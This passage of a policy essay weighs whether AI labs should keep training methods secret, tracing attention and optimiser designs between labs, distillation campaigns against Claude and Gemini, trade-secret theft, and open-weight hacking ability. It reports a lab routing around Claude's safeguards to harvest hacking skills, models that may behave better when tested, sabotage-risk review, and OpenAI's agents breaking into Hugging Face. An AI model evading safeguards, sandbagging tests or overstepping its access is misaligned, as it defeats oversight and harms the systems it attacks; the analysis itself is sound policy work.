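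All of the "Celebrity" models came from only 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975. The models averaged more than 5,000 downloads per uploader. The published technique directly helped a few thousand people, who then supplied a much larger number who didn't need to understand it. The true totals are higher, because the study could not count privately shared models, but a download doesn't prove that anyone made a harmful picture.

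It is less clear how much keeping the technique secret would have prevented. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when the German company Black Forest Labs released the weights of Flux, a better image model. Low-rank adaptation had been public for three years by then, but nobody outside the company could have applied it to Flux without the weights. By December, 44 per cent of the new low-rank adaptations of Flux on Civitai depicted real people. Hawkins and colleagues think that cheap fine-tuning was the main cause of the overall growth, but the timing suggests that each new set of open weights also added to it.

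## What do rival labs gain from each other's methods?

Developers of open-weight models usually publish technical reports that name the techniques they borrowed, so outsiders can trace a published method from one lab to the next. Evidence about unpublished methods comes from the records of companies and courts that caught people trying to obtain them.

### How DeepSeek's attention designs spread

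While a transformer writes, it stores a record of every earlier token, so long texts use a lot of memory. In 2024 DeepSeek introduced latent attention, which compresses these records. In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, compares a compressed record of 576 numbers with the 2,048 used by a common alternative, a saving of 72 per cent.

Moonshot adopted DeepSeek-V3's design in Kimi K2, released about seven months later, in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with latent attention "similar to DeepSeek-V3". Z.ai followed with GLM-5 in February 2026, which also adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, then less than six months old. In sparse attention, a small component called an indexer scores the earlier tokens, and the model reads only the highest-scoring ones. The later GLM-5.2 reads at most 2,048 of them, however long the text is, according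 to *LongStraw* (2026).

Z.ai reports that sparse attention cut attention computation for long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2 and halved the chip cost of handling 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek had shown how to convert an existing model to sparse attention, so Z.ai didn't have to train a new one. Z.ai's main conversion stage used 20 billion tokens, about 2% of what DeepSeek had used. Z.ai also tested other ways to save computation, using a smaller model. The simplest, which restricted half the layers to nearby text, lowered the score on one long-text test from 75 to 45.

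Z.ai had more trouble with latent attention. Transformers run several attention calculations, called heads, side by side, and Z.ai's usual optimiser settings didn't suit DeepSeek's version of them. With latent attention, the model scored 33.5 per cent on a programming test, against 38.5 with the older design. When Z.ai updated each head separately, the score rose to 36.7. DeepSeek had also chosen its number of heads to suit one Nvidia chip, so Z.ai cut the number by a third to make the model cheaper to run on other hardware. Z.ai could make these changes because it had engineers and enough computing power for test runs.

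### How Muon travelled between labs

Z.ai adjusted Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024. Muon came out of the public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model quickly, so the discovery came from cheap training runs, not a frontier lab.

AdamW, the usual optimiser, scales the adjustment to each weight separately. Muon treats a whole grid of weights as a unit. Any proposed adjustment $M$ can be written as

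$$M = U\Sigma V^{T},$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the strength of the adjustment in each of several independent directions. Muon replaces $M$ with approximately $UV^T$, which has the same strength in every direction. If the strengths are 0.9 in one direction and 0.01 in another, an unmodified adjustment almost ignores the second. Muon makes both close to 1 and then rescales the result.

Calculating $U$ and $V$ exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates the answer by repeating a simpler calculation. Each repetition leaves the directions as they are and changes every strength $\sigma$ to

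$$a\sigma + b\sigma^3 + c\sigma^5.$$

The constants make the borrowing easy to trace. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.7750$ and $c = 2.0315$ for the first eight of its ten repetitions, the same values that *Muon* (2025) took from earlier work. DeepSeek credits both Jordan's group and a 2025 paper from Moonshot. It copied Moonshot's rule for rescaling the adjustments, which let it keep the settings it had already worked out for AdamW, and added two repetitions with different constants. It left out QK-Clip, Moonshot's fix for an instability that Muon can cause, because its own attention design already prevented the problem.

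DeepSeek and its rival therefore gained from each other's methods. Other companies used these methods too. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model from the South Korean company Motif Technologies that uses Muon together with QK-Clip.

| Date | Model and developer | Attention | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Kimi K2, Moonshot | DeepSeek's latent attention | Muon with QK-Clip |
| February 2026 | GLM-5, Z.ai | DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention | Muon, applied to each head separately |
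| First half of 2026 | DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek | New designs built on its own sparse attention | Muon, partly following Moonshot |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot | A modified latent attention, with other new designs | Muon, applied to each head separately |
| August 2026 | Motif 3, Motif Technologies | Not traced here | Muon with QK-Clip |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own | Muon, applied to each head separately for part of attention |

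Three labs applied Muon to each attention head separately within about seven months. They may have copied one another or found the same fix independently. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) justifies the change by citing research on how attention heads differ, which fits either explanation. If the labs found the fix independently, secrecy at Z.ai would have delayed the other two by a few months at most.

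### What was Muon worth?

Estimates of Muon's saving differ widely. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) cites Moonshot's finding that Muon is about twice as efficient as Adam, a close relative of AdamW. Similarly, Muon needed 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's computation in the experiments in *Muon*. But *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a saving of only 10 to 15 per cent in training tokens, which is closer to the small lead over AdamW that Wen and colleagues found in their larger models.

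Denain and Wu's figures imply that Z.ai spent about $27 million on final training runs in roughly a year. If Z.ai used Muon for all of them and it saved 10 per cent, the same results would have cost $30 million with AdamW. If it saved half, they would have cost $54 million. Muon, which is free to use, would therefore have saved this medium-sized lab between $3 million and $27 million, not counting the cost of the experiments that other people had already paid for.

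Large labs may gain more than these averages suggest. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested Muon in runs of up to about $5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, including one with a 30-billion-weight Nvidia model. Muon matched or beat AdamW, and unlike AdamW, it kept improving with larger batches, meaning more text processed before each adjustment of the weights. Larger batches let a developer divide a run among more chips, which helps only developers that have those chips.

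Muon is also somewhat useful to people with little money. It stores one running value for each weight, while Adam stores two, so fine-tuning a downloaded model with Muon takes less memory. This is convenient for someone with one machine, but they could already fine-tune with older methods.

The published description also left out some of the reasons for Moonshot's success. According to *Dion3* (2026), the training software of the time happened to store weights in a way that suited Muon, and later versions stopped doing this. Moonshot's model was also made of many small grids of weights, which Muon can process with little computation, and the company divided the work among its chips in a way that needed little extra communication. Motif had to solve several problems of this kind before it could use Muon at scale. Even if a criminal group had the money for such a run, it would face the same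 problems.

Not all of this adoption is between Chinese companies, since DeepSeek-V4 also uses an attention technique for which it cites OpenAI. But the record covers only labs that publish what they do. Closed American labs can read all of these reports and may be gaining just as much from them, though outsiders can't tell which techniques they use.

### Distillation

A lab can also get some of a competitor's progress without learning its method. In distillation, a developer gives questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. If the teacher's answer to a question $x$ consists of the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the student's training reduces

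$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. A token to which the student gives a probability of 20 per cent adds 1.6 to the total. If training raises that probability to 80 per cent, the token adds only 0.2.

A lab that trains its model on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation, gains some of the benefit of the rival's expensive data, reinforcement learning and human feedback, even though the answers don't reveal the data mixture, optimiser or learning rate. Withholding a paper therefore does nothing to stop distillation. To stop it, a developer has to control who uses its model and how much of the model's reasoning they can see.

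Developers routinely distil their own models. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then distilled them into one. American companies object when others distil their models in breach of their terms of service, often through false accounts.

### Who tried to copy Claude and Gemini?

Google traced distillation attempts in 2025 to companies and researchers. One of these campaigns used more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected it while it was happening and took steps to protect the model's reasoning. Google saw no direct attacks on frontier models by state-backed hacking groups that year.

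Anthropic's numbers are much larger. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns and gave minimum totals for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
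|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but it averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half Alibaba's rate. Anthropic says that the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, used different methods. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax used a shell company to resell access to American models, probably to collect such transcripts.

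Not every exchange was necessarily used for training. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and gave them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, though it also saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Some of Alibaba's accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it is also uncertain how many exchanges belong to each company. Anthropic made the attributions from its own records, and it competes with all seven companies.

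The labs wanted Claude's help with their own research and training as well as its answers. Alibaba used Claude to help develop reinforcement learning environments and to research model architectures. Z.ai used it to write training tasks, filter data and grade other models' work. Good tasks and graders are among the scarcest resources in post-training, and a lab that can't buy or copy a competitor's collection can use the competitor's model to help build its own.

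Anthropic links this copying to misuse. In its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects, and the original model's safeguards did not carry over. Z.ai also tried to copy hacking skills before it released GLM 5.3. It gave up on Anthropic's Fable model because of its safeguards and switched to models it considered less well protected. Anthropic does not report how much GLM 5.3 gained, so Z.ai's success with those other models is harder to judge.

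### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies called this the core of the companies' development strategy (Paganini, 2026, *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*). They also listed the models that each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's report, but the agencies may have relied partly on evidence from Anthropic and other American developers, so the two accounts may not be independent.

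The advisory said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" (Associated Press, 2026), which is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them. China rejected the accusations the next day. In April, its embassy had called a similar White House claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the November 2026 Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

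The Chinese reply is right about the technique, as Anthropic concedes, but it doesn't address the charge of using fraudulent accounts. How much the Chinese labs gained is also disputed. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The technical reports give some support to the second view, because they describe attention designs and optimisers that a lab could not get from a chatbot's answers. But readers can't tell from a report on architecture where a model's skill at programming came from.

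Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models might not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He expected better detection to cut off companies that depended on distillation. The September figures suggest that detection had not yet cut them off.

### Stolen files and departing employees

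The best-documented theft of AI training secrets is by Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and took more than 500. The files described Google's AI chips, the network that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Papers on training methods tend to leave out this kind of information.

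Rongshu, a Chinese technology company, had offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to train large AI models. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

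In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage for China's benefit. The judge overturned the espionage convictions in August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge found no sign at the trial that Ding's Chinese colleagues were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. The judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison on the remaining counts. In October the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three related entities. Ding is appealing.

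The intended users were a technology company and a start-up that hoped to become a rival lab. But Ding also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government and wrote that he would help China obtain internationally competitive computing power. A state that supports its AI companies may benefit from stolen methods even if no official asked for them.

In an earlier case, another engineer, Anthony Levandowski, took files from Google's self-driving car project in 2015 and left to found a company that Uber soon bought. Uber settled with Waymo, the successor to Google's project, in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. In 2020, Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and he received a presidential pardon the following January.

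Most engineers who change employers take no files, but they remember what worked. A lab can lawfully hire someone who knows that a certain approach failed in a large run, which could save it millions of dollars. Pilz and colleagues thought staff moving between labs was the main way efficiency gains spread among them in 2023. Criminal gangs can't easily recruit from this small group, so withholding publications widens the gap between the gangs' access to methods and that of rival labs.

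### Are rivals short of methods or of chips?

Mertens and colleagues found that computing power explains most of the best models' performance, which suggests that chips matter more than know-how. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on shipments of advanced chips was. He was comparing chips with money, not know-how, so his remark doesn't show that DeepSeek had nothing to learn from other labs.

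Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate gave Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. By a rough calculation, a lab using the whole of the smaller site would need methods about 14 times as efficient to match a lab using the whole of the larger one. According to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*, Moonshot reports that changes to architecture, training and data made Kimi K3's overall scaling efficiency about 2.5 times that of the previous generation. The lab with fewer chips would need nearly three successive improvements of that size while the other lab made none. Published methods can't give it that advantage, because the other lab can read them too.

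The comparison covers two sites, so it is weak evidence of how much capacity any one company can rent abroad or combine from several data centres. Chinese labs have also come closer to the frontier than one would expect from a 14-fold gap. DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the best closed models in reasoning by three to six months.

Efficient methods are more valuable to labs that have too few chips. With a context of one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of its predecessor's computation for each new token and a tenth of the memory for earlier ones. If computation is the bottleneck, a lab can generate 3.7 times as many tokens on the same chips. Moonshot had good reason to want such savings in July 2026, when, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, it paused new subscriptions to Kimi because it had too little computing power. DeepSeek also released some of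 the software that speeds up its mixture-of-experts models, so rival labs can use that code without repeating the engineering. DeepSeek found the software 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives in general use.

### What the demand for secrets shows

Nearly all the known attempts to obtain unpublished training know-how, or to copy its results by distillation, came from companies or people hoping to start one. That supports the claim that secrecy mainly affects rival labs. The Russian-speaking criminals who attacked about thirty AI companies were an exception, but they wanted access to a finished model, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they were looking for a training recipe.

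But if malicious groups show no interest in pretraining secrets, the most likely reason is that they lack the chips and engineers to use them. This agrees with the cost figures but adds little to them. Their present behaviour also doesn't show what they would do with a recipe they could afford to run. A record of theft would miss the people who made image models of real women, because they used low-rank adaptation, a method Microsoft's researchers had published.

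Detection is also uneven. Google and Anthropic look for unusual volumes of requests, and a campaign of 151 million exchanges is much easier to notice than a few thousand spread over several months. Yet a few thousand might be enough to teach a small model one narrow skill. State intelligence agencies that steal files directly would not appear in API records, and a company acting for a government would look like any other company.

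The distillation records also show that a rival lab can serve people whom an American developer would refuse. Anthropic found that one request Moonshot passed to Claude came from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who asked whether a person under camera surveillance was behaving abnormally. The user did not need a training method, or even a model's weights, because Moonshot offered a finished service.

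## Can help to a rival lab reach malicious actors through open weights?

Defenders of secrecy argue that a published method can reach malicious actors through a rival lab that uses it to train a model and then releases the weights. They therefore say the objection to secrecy is wrong to treat rival labs and malicious actors as separate groups.

A frontier lab that publishes a training method helps malicious actors through open weights only if a well-funded rival uses the method to train a better model, the rival releases the weights, and a malicious actor uses them to do harm it could not otherwise have done.

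### From a paper to a rival's model

The first link fails if the rival would soon have had the method anyway. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, but several other labs released reasoning models within months, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough can have a "four minute mile" effect, in which rivals learn that something is possible and put in enough effort to work out the rest.

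Outsiders found AlphaFold 2, a later version of Google DeepMind's protein system, harder to replicate. A small academic team knew the outline of its design but not the exact architecture or the training innovations. Within seven months, the team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80 per cent on a measure of structural accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90. DeepMind published its full paper on the same day that the team published its own. An earlier paper from DeepMind would presumably have saved the team much of that work.

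The second link depends on the rival's resources. Epoch AI notes that even a lab that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the frontier lab moved further ahead. Frontier labs also read their rivals' papers, so sharing methods doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. The gap matters for commercial competition, but a malicious actor can benefit whenever the best open-weight model improves, even if closed models improve just as much.

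### How much do open models owe to frontier labs' papers?

Over the long run, open-weight models have depended heavily on research from frontier labs. Epoch AI credits Google and OpenAI with modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Nobody can make the published parts of that work secret again, so the useful question is how much recent progress comes from new papers by frontier labs.

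Open-weight models also improve through their developers' own research, such as DeepSeek's invention of latent attention and GRPO, and through public work such as the contest that produced Muon. More computation helps too. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, uses the same base model as its predecessor with much more post-training. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, attributes the model's success to Z.ai's skill, more reinforcement-learning tasks and a short wait between training and release. Lambert had also heard that American data companies were selling training environments to Chinese labs, which a frontier lab can't stop by withholding its papers.

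Analysts disagree about how much distillation contributes. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it can make a lab's computing power several times as effective. Lambert doubts that it was a major factor in GLM-5.3, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* concludes that it contributed relatively little to Moonshot's model. Both articles came out before Anthropic published its much larger September figures for copying by Chinese labs.

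These accounts suggest that recent papers from closed labs contributed only a modest share, though they are too imprecise to give a percentage. The share is modest partly because closed labs now publish so little, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if OpenAI or Anthropic published a complete training recipe.

### How long before a similar model is free?

The third link requires the rival to release its weights, and companies often change their minds about this. Epoch AI describes how Meta championed open models in 2024 and later moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved from closed models towards open ones after DeepSeek released R1. Alibaba releases most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024.

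Enough companies release weights to keep the best open models within months of the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release.

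Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The UK AI Security Institute estimates the gap for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

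| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability of the best open models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
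| Barry | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The private tests suggest that open models are less capable than their public scores imply. AISI found that the gap between open and closed models in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it had been through most of 2025. But its GLM-5.2 result predates any open-weight model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability.

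All these estimates are measured from a closed model's public release. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Lambert thinks American companies typically take months to release a model that Z.ai would release in days. So frontier labs' technical lead is probably longer than the gaps in the table. The table is still a fair guide to how soon an ability becomes available without the developer's supervision.

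### Have hostile groups used open weights?

State-backed hackers have used an open-weight model in malware. In June 2025, Google caught APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, using malware called PROMPTSTEAL. Joyce (2025) explains in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that the program posed as an image generator while it used a language model to write commands for stealing documents. Ukraine's computer emergency response team identified the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

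The case shows that a commercial lab's open model can end up in a hostile state's operation. It is weaker evidence that open weights gave the hackers an important new ability, because malware authors usually write such commands into the program themselves. The hackers also used a hosted copy of the model through Hugging Face's API, and somebody could have cut off their access. The case doesn't connect Qwen's ability to write the commands to any recent frontier paper.

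Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in a more recent automated attack on Taiwan's government. This isn't necessarily a case of open weights, because an open-source agent can call a closed model. The Malian surveillance system and the service built on Mistral's model are clearer examples of people using open weights privately or selling access to them.

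GLM-5.3 made more advanced cyber capabilities available to malicious actors for free. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete software attacks without human help, about five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. They also found its safeguards weak. They work at Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but other evaluators have also found the model capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each, which even a small criminal group could afford.

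It is unclear whether this has led to much more harm. Lambert wrote in autumn 2026 that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month with little visible effect. This was followed by "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws and reports of major hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, for instance, an attacker would still have to get the victim to visit a malicious website.

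A rise in reported software vulnerabilities can't establish whether open weights are helping malicious actors, because defenders also use AI to find and report flaws. Investigations would provide better evidence if they identified which model an attacker used and whether an older or closed model would have worked as well.

### What happens when the links multiply?

Suppose a published method could help a rival lab reach a dangerous level of hacking ability 60 days sooner. The chances in this table are invented, and each applies only if the conditions above it are met.

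| Condition | Chance | Expected head start left |
|---|---|---|
| The rival would not soon have had the method anyway | 50% | 30 days |
| The method works in the rival's own training | 60% | 18 days |
| The rival releases the weights | 60% | 10.8 days |
| A malicious actor uses them for harm it could not otherwise have done | 30% | 3.2 days |

The whole calculation is

$$60 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 \approx 3.2 \text{ days}.$$

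Each link is fairly plausible, but together they remove about 95 per cent of the head start, which supports the objection in the case of a single paper.

A published method is more likely to reach malicious actors through open weights when many labs can use it, because only one of those labs needs to release a model. In the table, one lab has a 36 per cent chance of using the method successfully and releasing the weights. If five labs each had that chance independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be $1 - 0.64^5$, or 89 per cent, and the expected head start would rise to about eight days. Real labs face similar commercial pressures and may answer to the same government, so their decisions aren't independent and the increase would be smaller.

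Small effects can also accumulate. If twenty methods each brought the dangerous model forward by 3.2 days and their effects added up, it would arrive about two months earlier, which is half of Epoch AI's average four-month gap. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about the whole field therefore matters here too.

### When the rival is a hostile state

The last two links don't apply if the lab that uses the method belongs to or works for a hostile state, because the state can use the model itself without releasing it. With the same invented figures, the expected head start is then 18 days instead of 3.2.

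Secrecy mainly holds back well-resourced labs, which in this case is its purpose. But a powerful state may be able to steal an unpublished method. If the chance that it would soon have had the method anyway is 90 per cent instead of 50, the expected head start from publication falls from 18 days to 3.6. Publication should therefore give the most help to governments that have chips and engineers but can't easily obtain other countries' secrets.

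It is often hard to say which labs belong in this category. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are companies with ordinary customers, and distilling an American model doesn't show that a company intends to attack anyone. Yet a government can use a private company's model or demand the company's help, as the apparent military request that Moonshot passed to Claude suggests. A company that is mainly a commercial rival can therefore also supply a hostile state.

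States can also use other developers' models, whether or not they build their own. APT28, for example, used Alibaba's. A finished model is evidently good enough for many operations, so the case for secrecy is strongest for abilities that no available model yet has.

### Withhold the method or the weights?

Keeping frontier training methods secret protects against misuse through open weights only if those methods could make open-weight models noticeably better and rivals cannot quickly get them by hiring staff, experimenting or studying products. Somebody also has to use the extra time to prepare.

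There is good evidence that defenders can use a delay. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations selected for Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before a similarly capable open model appeared. AISI likewise treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. But Anthropic provided this head start by restricting access to a model, so the example doesn't show that keeping the training method secret added any time.

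Others conclude that it is better to intervene in a developer's decision to release weights than to withhold a paper. A paper is only one possible contribution to a model, while the release decision affects everything that went into it, including the developer's own research and anything distilled from other models. The intervention has to come before the release because, as Pilz and colleagues warn, nobody can recall weights once they are public.

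This approach works only if someone can influence the labs that would release the most dangerous models, and other labs don't release equally good ones. Raschka's figures suggest how hard that is. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the frontier, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If only American companies stopped releasing weights, Kimi would still be available. If only Chinese companies stopped, and no other country had a better model than Ergo, the gap would grow by 84 days.

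Neither the United States nor China has closed this route. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models did not cover open ones as of August 2026. In China, Moonshot removed hacking data before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, but both companies still published the weights as planned. Lambert argues that the least careful lab determines how far a dangerous ability spreads.

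Restricting weights can also deprive defenders of useful tools. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defences developed against one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a criminal group can change tactics within a week, too fast for a hospital to adapt. He wants developers to keep dangerous abilities out of the models they release, a narrower measure than banning open models.

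A frontier lab can decide what it publishes but cannot stop its rivals from releasing model weights, so it may reasonably withhold an unusually powerful method even if restricting the release of weights would do more to prevent misuse. The case for withholding is strongest when rivals are unlikely to find the method soon and likely to release the weights of models they build with it. The case is weak for a routine improvement that several labs are already close to discovering.

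## Can regulators and safety researchers be told without telling everyone?

If a developer keeps a training method secret from everyone, the people who check whether its models are safe can't see it either. But there are few such people, and the developer can choose them, bind them by contract and monitor what they read. It could therefore show them the method without helping malicious actors or rival labs, provided nothing leaks.

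### What training details add to model access

Evaluators usually have only black-box access to a model, meaning they send it requests and read its answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what else a developer could give them. For example, a model that does badly on questions about dangerous biology may lack the knowledge, or may have it and refuse to use it. An evaluator who knows roughly how much relevant text remained in the training data after filtering can judge which is more likely and where to test harder.

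Training details are especially useful when a model might recognise a test and behave better than usual. METR raised this problem in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and answered more than two dozen questions. Some of what METR learned about training made it more confident in Anthropic's argument, and some made it less confident.

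Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, to be about as safe. METR thought the two models might differ too much for that argument to give strong assurance, partly because of what Anthropic had told it privately about changes in scale and training. METR also doubted Anthropic's evidence on whether its reinforcement-learning tasks rewarded a model for seeking power, which METR could not have found out by questioning the finished model. Anthropic then shared more results from an automated scan of the tasks. The scan had failed on 4 per cent of them, but staff had checked those by hand, and METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

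Investigators also need training records to explain an accident. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would try to trace the behaviour to particular reinforcement-learning runs and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. With model access alone, they could reproduce the behaviour but could only guess at its cause.

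METR's own inquiry at OpenAI that August was narrower. Three researchers spent a total of six days on site, and the inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, according to the summary reposted by beSpacific (2026).

Regulators can use training details to decide which rules apply to a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, and its developer then has extra safety duties. A regulator can't determine the number of operations by querying the model.

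Few of these tasks require the details that would save a rival lab the most money. An evaluator can judge what a reinforcement-learning task rewards without knowing the learning rate. The information useful to evaluators and to rivals overlaps most for data, because the fullest disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe includes the proportions of the data mixture, the filtering rules and how the developer generates synthetic text.

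### Ways to tell only some people

| Form of disclosure | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Results without settings | That a method works, and how well | Outsiders can't check or repeat the work |
| Delayed publication | The whole method, after a wait | It comes too late to influence the model's release |
| Confidential report to a regulator | Little or nothing | The regulator needs staff who can understand it and keep it safe |
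| Supervised access for evaluators | The evaluators' conclusions | The developer may control what they see or publish |

OpenAI chose results without settings when it printed the form of GPT-4's scaling equation but not the constants.

Security researchers usually delay publishing a software flaw until the developer has had time to fix it, a practice Hall and colleagues call coordinated disclosure. A training method has no fix to wait for, but a lab could base the delay on how soon its rivals would probably find the method themselves. If rivals would need eight months, publishing after six would save them only two, and safety researchers would still get the full description.

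Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising access through temporary accounts, reading rooms on the developer's premises, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and systems that let evaluators search a dataset without copying it. Cryptographic tools could eventually let evaluators verify facts about a model without seeing the secrets behind them, but these tools are still too inefficient for very large computations.

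Evaluators also need enough time to read and use any extra documents they receive. Under the EU's code of practice, 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week at most.

Confidential access still carries some risk. An evaluator who works for several labs may pass on know-how without meaning to, as engineers do when they change employers. Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security.

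### What the EU and California require

The EU has a confidential channel for disclosing training methods. The AI Act sets the disclosure duties, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. California's training-data law, AB 2013, covers only data and has no such channel.

| | European Union | California, AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
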